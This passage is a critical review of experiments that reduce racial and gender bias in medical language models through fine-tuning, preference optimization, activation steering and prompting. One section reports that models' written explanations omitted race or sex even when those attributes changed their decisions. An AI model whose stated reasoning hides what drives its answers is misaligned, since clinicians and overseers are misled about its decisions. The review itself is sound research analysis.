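Benkirane and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,409 examples balanced by gender and ethnicity. The model had to give only the letter of the right answer. The table shows its accuracy on each version of the test cases, in percentage points above or below its accuracy when that attribute (gender or ethnicity) was left out.

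| Patient in the case | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between women and men shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the model now did worse whenever a case stated the patient's sex. The widest gap between two ethnic groups grew from 6.0 points to 7.9, and the groups' order changed. In an over-correction, accuracy for Black patients went from 6 points above that for white patients to 4 points below.

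This result is odd, since the balanced training set gave the model no reason to favour any group. Chance may explain much of it. Each ethnicity had at most 288 test answers, drawn from only 96 cases in three gender versions, so a difference of 2.5 points is about seven answers. Benkirane and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not repeat the fine-tuning to see whether the same groups gain and lose. They also leave out the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy, so readers can't tell from the table whether accuracy for Black patients fell or merely rose less than for the others.

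### What the skew measure shows

The study's summary measure is SkewSize, which Albuquerque and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each class of correct answer, it starts with an effect size v, which shows how strongly the model's answers depend on the patient's group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). SkewSize is the skewness of those effect sizes:

SkewSize = mean of ((v − m) / s)³

Here m is the average effect size and s is the standard deviation. A positive value means a few classes have much stronger bias than the rest, and a negative value means a few have much weaker bias. After fine-tuning, the value went from −0.25 to −0.02 for gender and from −0.49 to 0.60 for ethnicity. Benkirane and colleagues treat zero as the best value and conclude that fine-tuning reduced gender bias and amplified ethnic bias.

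However, the measure describes how evenly bias is spread over the classes, not how much there is, so a value of zero does not mean that bias is absent. Effect sizes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a skewness of exactly zero, and so do effect sizes a tenth as large. In this test the classes are presumably the four answer letters, which the researchers had shuffled, so a stronger effect for "B" than for "C" has no medical meaning. The accuracy differences are a better guide. They show a slightly smaller gender gap and a somewhat larger ethnic gap, though both results are uncertain.

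Benkirane and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy of the model on 4,044 examples, this time to explain correct answers it was given. They used a program that turns text into lists of numbers to score how masculine or feminine the explanations' wording was. The median score for female patients went from 3.02, which is strongly feminine, to 0.13. But the wording became more masculine for every ethnic group, and in cardiology, where it already leaned masculine, the score went from −1.24 to −1.94. No clinician reviewed the explanations, so it is unknown whether a doctor would notice the difference.

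### Instructions on the same cases

The same study tested three prompts on eight models, using 2,200 versions of 140 original cases. The first prompt contained only the question. The second added an instruction to avoid bias and gender stereotyping, and the third also instructed the model to reason about the patient's background and about bias in healthcare.

The results depended heavily on the model. With the plain instruction, the widest accuracy gap between male, female and unspecified patients narrowed in four models and widened in the other four. With reasoning added, it narrowed in three and widened in five.

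A gap can also narrow because accuracy falls. In Claude 3 Haiku, the instruction cut the gap from 3.1 points to 1.1, almost entirely because accuracy fell by about 2 points for male and unspecified patients, while accuracy for women rose by only 0.1. In GPT-4o, the instruction narrowed the gap from 2.0 points to 1.1 but lowered accuracy for all three groups. Adding reasoning raised accuracy above the starting level for all three, but the gap widened again to 2.1.

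SkewSize can be misleading, as GPT-4 Turbo's results show. The instruction moved the model's ethnicity score from −0.68 to 0.06, which Benkirane and colleagues describe as reduced bias, but accuracy fell for every ethnic group, by 2.1 to 4.3 points.

### Training on preferred answers

Training on swapped copies requires a correct answer for every case, but many medical questions can be answered correctly in different words. Preference optimization requires only two answers and a judgement about which is better. Poulain and colleagues used it to correct four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two medical models, Meditron and OpenBioLLM.

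The researchers began with about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA, a collection that medical experts and models had written to draw out biased answers. A question might ask, for example, how to treat severe pain after knee surgery. A stronger "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, first answers it with no information about the patient's identity. The teacher then rewrites the question to include a randomly chosen identity, such as a Hispanic woman. The model being corrected answers the rewritten question twice. Another program measures how close each answer is in meaning to the teacher's, and the closer one becomes the preferred answer.

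Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The method, SimPO, minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( (β/|w|) log P(w | x) − (β/|l|) log P(l | x) − γ )

In this formula, x is the question, w is the preferred answer, l is the other answer, and |w| and |l| are their lengths in tokens. P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly differences count, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher than the other. The formula divides by length because a long answer has a lower total probability just from having more tokens.

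Suppose β is 2, the margin γ is 0.5, and the average log probability per token is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the other. The difference multiplied by β is 0.4, which is below the margin, and the loss is 0.74. If training moves the averages to −0.9 and −1.5, the loss drops to 0.40. It would drop by the same amount if they moved to −1.3 and −1.9, although both answers would then be less probable than before. A falling loss therefore shows that the preferred answer has become more probable relative to the other, but the model may still have become less likely to give it.

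Poulain and colleagues tested the models on other datasets, covering pain treatment, referrals and imaging, and judgements about patients in triage. Before training, OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending imaging differed by more than 15 percentage points between at least two groups in 6 of 10 questions, and the largest difference was 35 points. The difference exceeded 15 points in 2 of the 10 questions for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Meditron showed significant differences in some pain tasks but almost none in referral and imaging tasks.

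After training, the largest differences between groups shrank in all four models. Meditron no longer showed significant differences in the pain tasks, and the significant differences in the triage task disappeared. On pain after surgery, Llama 3.1 improved most and Gemma 2 least. An average reduction is hard to state because the researchers present most of these results as charts.

This is better evidence than the JAMA experiment, since the gains appeared in several models and on tasks outside the training set. But the experiment still lacks a control. The models learned to imitate Gemini's answers, and that alone might have made them more consistent. Training a second copy of each model on the same questions without identities would show how much the identities contributed. The loss of significant differences is also weaker evidence than an equivalence test would be.

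The training compares two candidate answers to the same question about the same patient, so it never directly compares answers about different patients. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that both candidates may be fair or both unfair. The model learns to answer a question about a Hispanic woman as the teacher would if the question had not mentioned her ethnicity or gender. This is suitable only when those details are irrelevant to the question.

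### What happens if the teacher is biased

Even if Gemini gives worse advice about Black patients than about white ones, that bias can't directly affect its reference answers, because the questions don't state the patient's race. Poulain and colleagues tested a similar case by using each biased model as its own teacher. The models' bias still fell, by only slightly less than with Gemini as the teacher. Gemini was also better at preserving the models' medical knowledge.

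The corrected model can still inherit other faults from the teacher. If the teacher undertreats pain in general, the corrected model will learn to undertreat it in every group. The teacher may also answer a question with no stated identity as if the patient were a typical man, in which case the corrected model learns to give other patients advice suited to men. The teacher also writes the version of the question that states an identity, so it could add a stereotyped detail even though the group is chosen at random.

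The risk is greater when the judge can see the patient's identity. In many training methods, a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences, scores each answer. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) explain that demographic skews in those preferences pass through the reward model into the final model. They add fairness criteria to the reward model's training and prove that its fairness carries over to the final model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made general models more helpful but increased the effect of irrelevant demographic details, partly because the reward model reacted to them. Its proposed correction, which compares answers to both versions of a question under the same prompt, reduced the bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

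Both studies concern general models, but they matter for medicine because developers use reinforcement learning on medical models too. A hospital that removes bias from a model by fine-tuning could bring it back by later training the model for helpfulness.

### A stronger signal for under-served groups

A model can also be biased because it learns more from some groups than from others. *C2PO* (2025) points out that existing methods for fairer preference optimization often need expensive group labels or hand-picked data. Medical records frequently lack those labels. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses labels where they exist and infers groups where they don't, and tests it on models that diagnose from medical images and write out their reasoning.

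EQPO modifies a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and learns from how each answer compares with the others:

signal = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one answer in five is right, it gets a signal of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Every question counts alike, so a group with 100 times as many images has 100 times as much influence. EQPO divides the signal by a factor T for the patient's group and by another for the type of image:

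T = √N × average reward

N is the number of cases. Dividing by T gives more weight to small groups and to groups that the model gets wrong more often. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and the model is equally accurate on both, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to 9%. If the model is instead right 80% of the time for the large group and 40% for the small one, that share rises to about 17%.

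Dai and colleagues' method can't directly help with the hardest cases. When all the answers to a question are wrong, the signal is zero, and dividing it by T leaves it at zero. They identify this zero signal as one way GRPO neglects minority patients.

Where demographic labels are missing, EQPO sorts cases by the rewards the model's answers earned, which groups questions of similar difficulty. The resulting clusters only weakly matched patients' real age and sex groups, scoring 0.11 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In mammograms, however, 33% of patients in one cluster were in the oldest age group, compared with 3% in another. EQPO therefore mostly finds difficult cases, which sometimes come from under-served groups.

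The training data consisted of about 280,000 images from seven public datasets, including chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, skin images and ultrasound. The table compares ordinary GRPO, GRPO with resampling (a form of rebalancing), and EQPO with and without labels. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The last three columns show gaps between age and sex groups, so lower is better.

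| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | F1 | F1 gap | Sensitivity gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3, GRPO | 76.6 | 0.301 | 0.092 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| QoQ-Med3, resampling | 77.5 | 0.277 | 0.087 | 6.8 | 32.2 |
| QoQ-Med3, EQPO | 78.7 | 0.302 | 0.053 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| QoQ-Med3, EQPO without labels | 79.2 | 0.294 | 0.072 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| MedGemma, GRPO | 80.0 | 0.312 | 0.080 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
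| MedGemma, resampling | 80.8 | 0.284 | 0.084 | 6.7 | 23.8 |
| MedGemma, EQPO | 81.8 | 0.322 | 0.072 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| MedGemma, EQPO without labels | 79.2 | 0.351 | 0.107 | 11.6 | 25.2 |

EQPO reduced the F1 gap by 43% and raised accuracy by 2 points on QoQ-Med3, an image-reading model from the same research group. But the predictive parity gap grew from 16.6 to 22.7, so the reliability of a positive answer varied more across groups. On MedGemma, the predictive parity gap halved, but the F1 gap shrank by only 9% and the sensitivity gap hardly changed. Such mixed results are unsurprising because the fairness criteria conflict when disease rates differ between groups.

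Without demographic labels, EQPO narrowed most gaps on QoQ-Med3 but widened all three on MedGemma, while giving the best F1 in the table. The abstract reports a 27.2% narrower predictive parity gap on MedGemma together with a 12.5% higher F1 "even without any demographic labels". Neither version achieved both results, because the narrower gap came from the version with labels and the higher F1 from the version without them.

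Resampling, the most direct test of rebalancing in these experiments, lowered F1 in both models and barely changed the F1 gap. On QoQ-Med3, it cut the sensitivity gap by about a third but nearly doubled the predictive parity gap. These results suggest that repeating records from smaller groups is a weak correction by itself, though they may not apply to race in written cases because the experiments compared image models by age and sex.

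### Access, untrained groups and lost accuracy

The methods a hospital can use depend first on its access to the model. Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's own service, so their method needs only a set of cases with correct answers and a supplier that offers fine-tuning. Poulain and colleagues' method requires a model whose weights (its internal numbers) the hospital can change. To reduce computation, they trained two thin matrices in place of each large one. At rank 8, for example, this means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix. EQPO also requires access to the weights. Dai and colleagues trained on four high-end processors, though EQPO itself added less than 0.1% to the training time, and they have released two finished models.

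There is little evidence that any of these corrections helps groups outside the training set. The swapped JAMA cases used the same five ethnicities in training and testing, and results differed even among those. Preference optimization carried over to new medical tasks, but the tests varied race and gender, as the training had. EQPO's label-free version could in principle help a group that nobody thought to label, but its results cover only age and sex. None of the three studies tested income, housing or dialect, all of which changed models' answers in other tests. A simple test would leave one group out of the training and check whether its gap shrinks along with the others.

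Poulain and colleagues found no major decrease in accuracy on 500 questions about medical research abstracts. If the training changed whether the model was right on 10% of those questions, a test of that size could reliably detect only a net accuracy change of about four percentage points or more. Reading abstracts is also a different task from deciding on pain relief, so the test could miss a loss of accuracy in those decisions. EQPO has better accuracy results, scoring higher than GRPO on both models in the table. On MedGemma, though, F1 improved in only 25 of 33 patient groups, so a developer who requires that no group's performance fall would need to examine the other eight.

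## Experiments on the model's internal activations

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model's weights. Researchers can instead change its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a case. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. If a pattern in those numbers tracks the patient's race, researchers might be able to remove it while preserving the information about the rest of the case.

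### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the list in a longer but more readable form. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, give the first step as

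z = φ(Wh + b)

Here h is the original list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and φ is a simple function applied to each entry. The entries of z are called features. A decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. According to *SteerRM* (2026), training minimizes

loss = ‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term penalizes lost information, the second penalizes having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, only a few features are active on any token, and many of them match a recognizable concept. The rebuilt list is never a perfect copy, so the features miss some information.

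Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest. Labels based on general text can mislead in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled as vehicle repair was active in text about heart valve replacements, so they had a model write new labels from hospital notes. Researchers can strengthen a feature by raising its value or switch it off by setting it to zero. They then decode the result back into activations and let the model continue running.

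### A race feature that also fires on cocaine and prison

In a study first posted in November 2025, Ahsan and Wallace examined the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model. They used ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, attached to the middle layer. They ran discharge summaries of Black and white patients through the models, recorded each feature's highest value in each summary, and trained a simple classifier to predict race from those values.

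In both models, the feature that best predicted a patient's race fired on "African-American". By itself it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

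To test whether the feature affects answers, the researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Each model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and explain its answer. The researchers strengthened the feature by adding a multiple of its largest value. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 points in the larger one.

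These figures probably overstate the bias in ordinary use. The researchers chose the multiple by testing on 100 other summaries, using a score that rises with the share of "yes" answers as long as the text stays fluent. The feature also fires on gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may suggest violence directly as well as making the model treat the patient as Black. Writing "Black" into the same summaries would help separate the two effects. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect, because the researchers could not find a clean "white" feature in the middle layer and used one from a later layer.

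### Written reasoning that leaves out race

None of the explanations in the belligerence test gave race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model first answered "no". When the feature was strengthened, it wrote "African American" on the line for race and answered "yes", citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A clinician reading that explanation would have no reason to think that race had affected the answer.

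The same thing happens when the cue is in the text. This is a less artificial test, since a model may have no way to report a change that researchers made to its activations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models that screen job applicants. In the 63 résumés it examined where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, the model's reasoning never acknowledged either.

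*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found a similar result when models chose between physicians. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of 21,143 stated reasons, but accounted for about 3.0% and 3.5% of the weight in the choices. Checking a model's explanations for mentions of race or sex is therefore a poor way to detect bias. These results don't show whether writing out reasoning makes the decisions fairer.

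### Switching the race features off

Ahsan and Wallace first tried the correction on a simple task, in which the model invents a short story about a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 stories per condition and compared switching off the race feature with instructing the model to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of stories with a Black patient.

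| Condition | Gemma 2 size | No correction | Anti-bias prompt | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Switching off the feature worked better than the prompt for all three conditions. The researchers treat a lower share as better but set no target, and fibroids are more common among Black women. Still, even 0.46 for cocaine abuse is more than three times Black people's share of the US population.

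The next tests were closer to clinical work. The models read real hospital notes and answered whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or fibroids, or read Q-Pain cases and answered whether to offer pain relief. Each case appeared once with a Black patient and once with a white one. The researchers compared the model's internal scores for the two possible answers:

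gap = [score(yes) − score(no)] for the Black patient − [score(yes) − score(no)] for the white patient

The gaps are differences in log odds. The largest, 0.51 for fibroids, would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%, while the 0.15 gap for cocaine abuse would raise it only to 54%. All five gaps were statistically significant, but not all of them disadvantaged Black patients. On Q-Pain, the smaller model favoured Black patients when offering pain relief, while the larger model favoured white patients.

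This time, the researchers switched off every feature they judged to be about race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The models' overall preference for "yes" or "no" changed by between 0.01% and 2.9%. These small changes alone do not show that the correction failed, because the gap between patients may also be small. If the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores is 5.15 for the Black patient and 5.00 for the white one, removing the whole gap by lowering 5.15 to 5.00 would be a change of only 2.9%.

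The gaps themselves are better evidence, and they changed little. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension, while the other three stayed the same. Switching the features off in five layers at once brought no significant improvement.

A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, it over-corrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients. The other method had done better on the invented stories, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked the one that worked less well on realistic tasks.

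### Is race entangled with clinical concepts?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model represents race in a few places during a simple task, but that in a complex case the representation is more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. If some of the model's associations with Black patients are in its features for hypertension or cocaine, switching off the race features leaves those associations in place, and switching off the clinical features too would impair diagnosis.

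Earlier work supports the idea that race is dispersed. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. They had OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, write cases of multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. At least 94% of the patients were women. They then copied the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into a single middle layer, at the end of the disease name. When they doubled the copied values, every patient was male.

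Changing race was harder. It depended on an early layer as well as several middle ones, and patching neighbouring layers together worked better than patching a single layer. This may be another reason for Ahsan and Wallace's weak results, since they intervened only from the middle layer onwards, after the word "African-American" may already have influenced other parts of the model's processing. The two studies used different models, though, so the layers may not correspond.

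Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that three open models mix race with geography and language. Many of the individual units that responded to race in sentences from hospital notes also represented countries, languages or surnames. When the models had to guess a patient's race from indirect cues, such as the need for an interpreter, Llama 3.1 classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. After the researchers reversed the units tied to explicit racial terms, about 80% of Llama's answers were right. Stronger interventions made some answers unusable. The researchers did not test whether the same units affect diagnosis or treatment, so it remains unclear whether the models also mix race with clinical concepts.

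Information about race can be too dispersed for an autoencoder to isolate even outside medicine. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer, but Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace it to specific autoencoder features. Ahsan and Wallace's method may therefore have failed because the features miss much of the information about race, whether or not that information is entangled with clinical concepts.

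A method that does not rely on such features has worked in hiring. Karvonen and Marks subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other, which gives a direction u that separates the groups. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if the two groups average 2 and 6 along u, every activation's value along u is set to 4. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer and every token. In their realistic tests, which added details such as a description of the employer, instructions against bias left gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The edit cut the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the only sign of race was the applicant's college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

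Applying this edit to Ahsan and Wallace's hospital notes would be a good test of the entanglement hypothesis. The hypothesis would gain support if the gap closed only when accuracy fell. If the gap closed without a loss of accuracy, that would mean race was separable and the chosen features had missed it. A second test would be to ask the model the same question about a one-line case, a paragraph and a full note, and see whether switching off the race features has less effect as clinical detail increases.

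A correction that reduces bias in one medical task might not work in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) derived a correction from university admissions and applied it to hiring. It cut the measured bias by 63% in a Gemma model, but corrections transferred poorly in Llama 3.2. A hospital might therefore need separate corrections for triage and pain relief.

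### Correcting only some answers

*DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods struggle when the goal is equal outcomes across groups. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, found a similar problem on clinical notes. They asked Llama 3.1 whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and changed one word giving the patient's gender. The answer changed in 25.1% of cases, from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. Two existing methods that add a correcting pattern to the activations barely helped. One fixed 3 more answers than it spoiled, and the other fixed 19 more.

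Sakib and colleagues' own method reads the activations but changes only the final scores for "yes" and "no". It estimates which answer the model favours at each layer. If a middle layer and the last layer favour the same answer and the preference has grown, the method shifts the final scores further towards that answer. If the preference is for "yes" but has not grown enough, it shifts the scores towards "no". If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the scores unchanged.

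On the notes used to test the other two methods, this method corrected 146 more answers than it made wrong. Over the full set, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell most for hypertension (to 38.0%) but rose for two of the 16 diseases. The method corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word and 4.9% of the others, so the improvement seems to come mainly from reducing the effect of gender. The improvement is modest, and the researchers did not test race.

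### A detector that needs open weights

Internal tests can still help find bias. Swapping the patient's group label shows whether the answer changes, while the model's internal features can show what it associates with that group, including associations a tester would not have thought to look for, such as cocaine and incarceration.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words and used patching to assign each patient a sex. OLMo judged the patients at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often as women than as men. In a parallel test of race, it judged patients at risk 8.3 points more often as Black than as white. When the sex or race was stated in words instead, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. Both methods found differences in the same direction, but the racial difference was nearly twice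 as large with patching, so the size of a patched effect is not a reliable estimate of bias in normal use.

An internal association may also have no effect on decisions. The models in Tripathy and Buckmann's study treated Black and white applicants equally, but nearly all decisions reversed when the researchers added the internal difference between the groups back at certain layers. They had multiplied that difference by between 5 and 40, so the reversals show that it can affect decisions but not that it normally does. Gao and colleagues' method measures bias from activations alone, and they report that a patient's insurance status skewed diagnoses in simulated cases. But the method's correlation with standard bias measures ranged from −0.94 to 1.00, depending on the model and the measure. A hospital should therefore confirm an internal finding with a counterfactual test before relying on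 it.

All these methods need access to a model's activations, so Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues used OLMo, although the stereotyped cases that prompted their study came from GPT-4, a closed model. A sparse autoencoder must also be trained for the specific model being studied, and Ahsan and Wallace chose Gemma 2 partly because Google had already released a set for it. The supplier of a closed model could run the same tests and publish the results, but a hospital that buys the service could not repeat the tests.

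## Experiments on prompting

A hospital that buys a closed model cannot edit its activations, but it can usually change the prompt. Researchers have tested four ways to reduce bias through the prompt.

The simplest prompting method is an instruction not to discriminate. A model predicts text that fits what came before, so an answer that follows a demand for equal treatment should be less likely to discriminate. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then writes several sentences about the blood pressure and the ECG, and these should influence its answer more than the two words "Black woman". Worked examples are a fixed set of solved cases placed before the question and chosen to avoid repeating the stereotype. The fourth method searches past records for a case that resembles the current patient's and adds it to the prompt with its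 outcome.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) took 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston emergency department and made a second version of each with the patient's sex and first name changed. Five models rated both versions on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). A plain prompt asked only for the rating and a brief justification. A second added the instruction "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment". A third told the model to work through the complaint, vital signs and likely resources before rating.

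In the table, the net gap is the number of pairs per 100 in which the woman got the less urgent rating, minus the number in which the man did. It is calculated from the study's flip rates and female-to-male ratios.

| Model | Flip rate (%): plain | Instruction | Step by step | Net gap: plain | Instruction | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
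| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 57.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 46.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | 48.9 | 63.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

The instruction reduced Gemini's net gap by two thirds without lowering its agreement with the human triage ratings. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek, the model with the largest gap against women. GPT-4.1 Nano overcorrected, going from almost no gap to a 4.2-point gap against men.

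Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction made some models more sensitive to gender by drawing attention to it. The higher flip rates could also mean that the instruction made ratings less stable in general. When the researchers replaced a patient's name with another of the same sex and race, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its ratings, not far below the 12.0% it changed when they altered both name and sex. They measured the instability floor only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%, so the two explanations are hard to separate for Mistral. The reversal in GPT-4.1 Nano is firmer evidence of an effect on gender bias, because general instability would not favour women.

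Mixed results are typical of such instructions, including those that Benkirane and colleagues and Ahsan and Wallace tested.

Some guidance recommends nearly the opposite, telling the model to keep health inequalities in mind. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added one sentence of this kind to 2,000 medical questions and gave them to 47 models. The share of answers mentioning a race, income level or other characteristic that was not in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. A neutral sentence of similar length had far less effect, so the added length was not the cause.

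Most of these additions were harmless remarks about populations. But in 2.4% of answers, the added detail changed the option the model chose, nearly always to a wrong one. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in a 40-year-old woman. When the added sentence mentioned disparities affecting minorities, the model discussed rates in Black and Hispanic women, though the case gave no race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis instead. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so a check of average accuracy could easily miss the problem.

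### Reasoning before the answer

In the triage study, step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the human ratings in all five models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemini fell from 0.598 to 0.006 because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its net gap of zero is therefore not evidence of fairness. Young and Matthews think listing risk factors led the models to treat each one as a reason for more urgency. They note that a reasoning prompt tied more closely to the triage scale might do better.

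A ratio alone can hide a growing bias, as DeepSeek's result shows. With the plain prompt, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and with reasoning only 1.35 times as often. But reasoning also made the two ratings differ in more than half of all pairs, so the net gap nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 per 100 pairs.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The study used 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology* and gave each patient one of four races or ethnicities and one of two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered three times per version, using written descriptions of the findings in one round and the images in another. Three radiologists judged the diagnoses.

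Horiuchi and colleagues compared a basic prompt with two others. One, which they call self-consistency, told the model to repeat the diagnostic process ten times and reconcile the results. (Self-consistency usually means running the model several times and taking the most common answer.) The other, chain-of-thought, told the model to think step by step. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the number of significant differences between patient groups fell from ten with the basic prompt to four with self-consistency and none with chain-of-thought. The researchers suggest that chain-of-thought may reduce bias.

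### Do fewer significant results mean less bias?

Horiuchi and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each of three prompts and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They found 14 significant results in total, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The split of ten, four and none is more uneven than we would expect from chance alone, but the comparisons are not independent. With images and the basic prompt, Gemini happened to diagnose Hispanic women unusually well, at 28.9%. That figure accounts for three of the ten significant results, because it is used in the comparisons of Hispanic women with white women, Black women and Hispanic men.

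The size of the differences is a better guide than their number. For each model and type of input, I calculated the spread between the highest and lowest published accuracies across the eight identities. The last column shows the average of these six spreads.

| Prompt | Significant differences, out of 96 | Average spread in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 2.5 |
| Self-consistency | 4 | 2.1 |
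| Chain-of-thought | 0 | 2.3 |

The spread hardly changed, and it was smaller with self-consistency than with chain-of-thought. A result can also lose statistical significance, and so drop out of the count, without changing much. When GPT-5 used images, the odds of a correct diagnosis for Black women were 0.90 times those for white women with the basic prompt (p = 0.0496) and 0.95 times with chain-of-thought (p = 0.40). The two confidence intervals mostly overlap. The researchers did not directly test whether each gap changed, and their data are equally consistent with there being no bias to reduce, or none that a study of this size could detect.

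### Models that already reason

Many current models reason before answering without being told to, so the instruction to "think step by step" is partly redundant. Researchers can instead vary how much the model reasons. *Artificial Intolerance* raised the reasoning effort of only the most biased model for each disease and found that this partly offset the effect of stigmatizing notes on treatment decisions. However, a model picked for its extreme score will often score less extremely the next time, so some of the improvement may not be due to the extra reasoning.

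That paper also lists Gemini 3 Flash among the models whose internal reasoning cannot be switched off, but Young and Matthews class it as a non-reasoning model. If it was already reasoning under their plain prompt, its collapse shows the effect of a particular set of steps, not of reasoning in general. Their later pain audit tested models at different reasoning settings and found no significant overall gap for extra reasoning to reduce.

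Two studies outside medicine disagree, probably because they measured different things. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave reasoning models up to 8,192 tokens to think about 30 decisions designed to trigger cognitive biases such as anchoring. More thinking did not reliably reduce these biases in any model, and no reasoning model did better than its non-reasoning counterpart.

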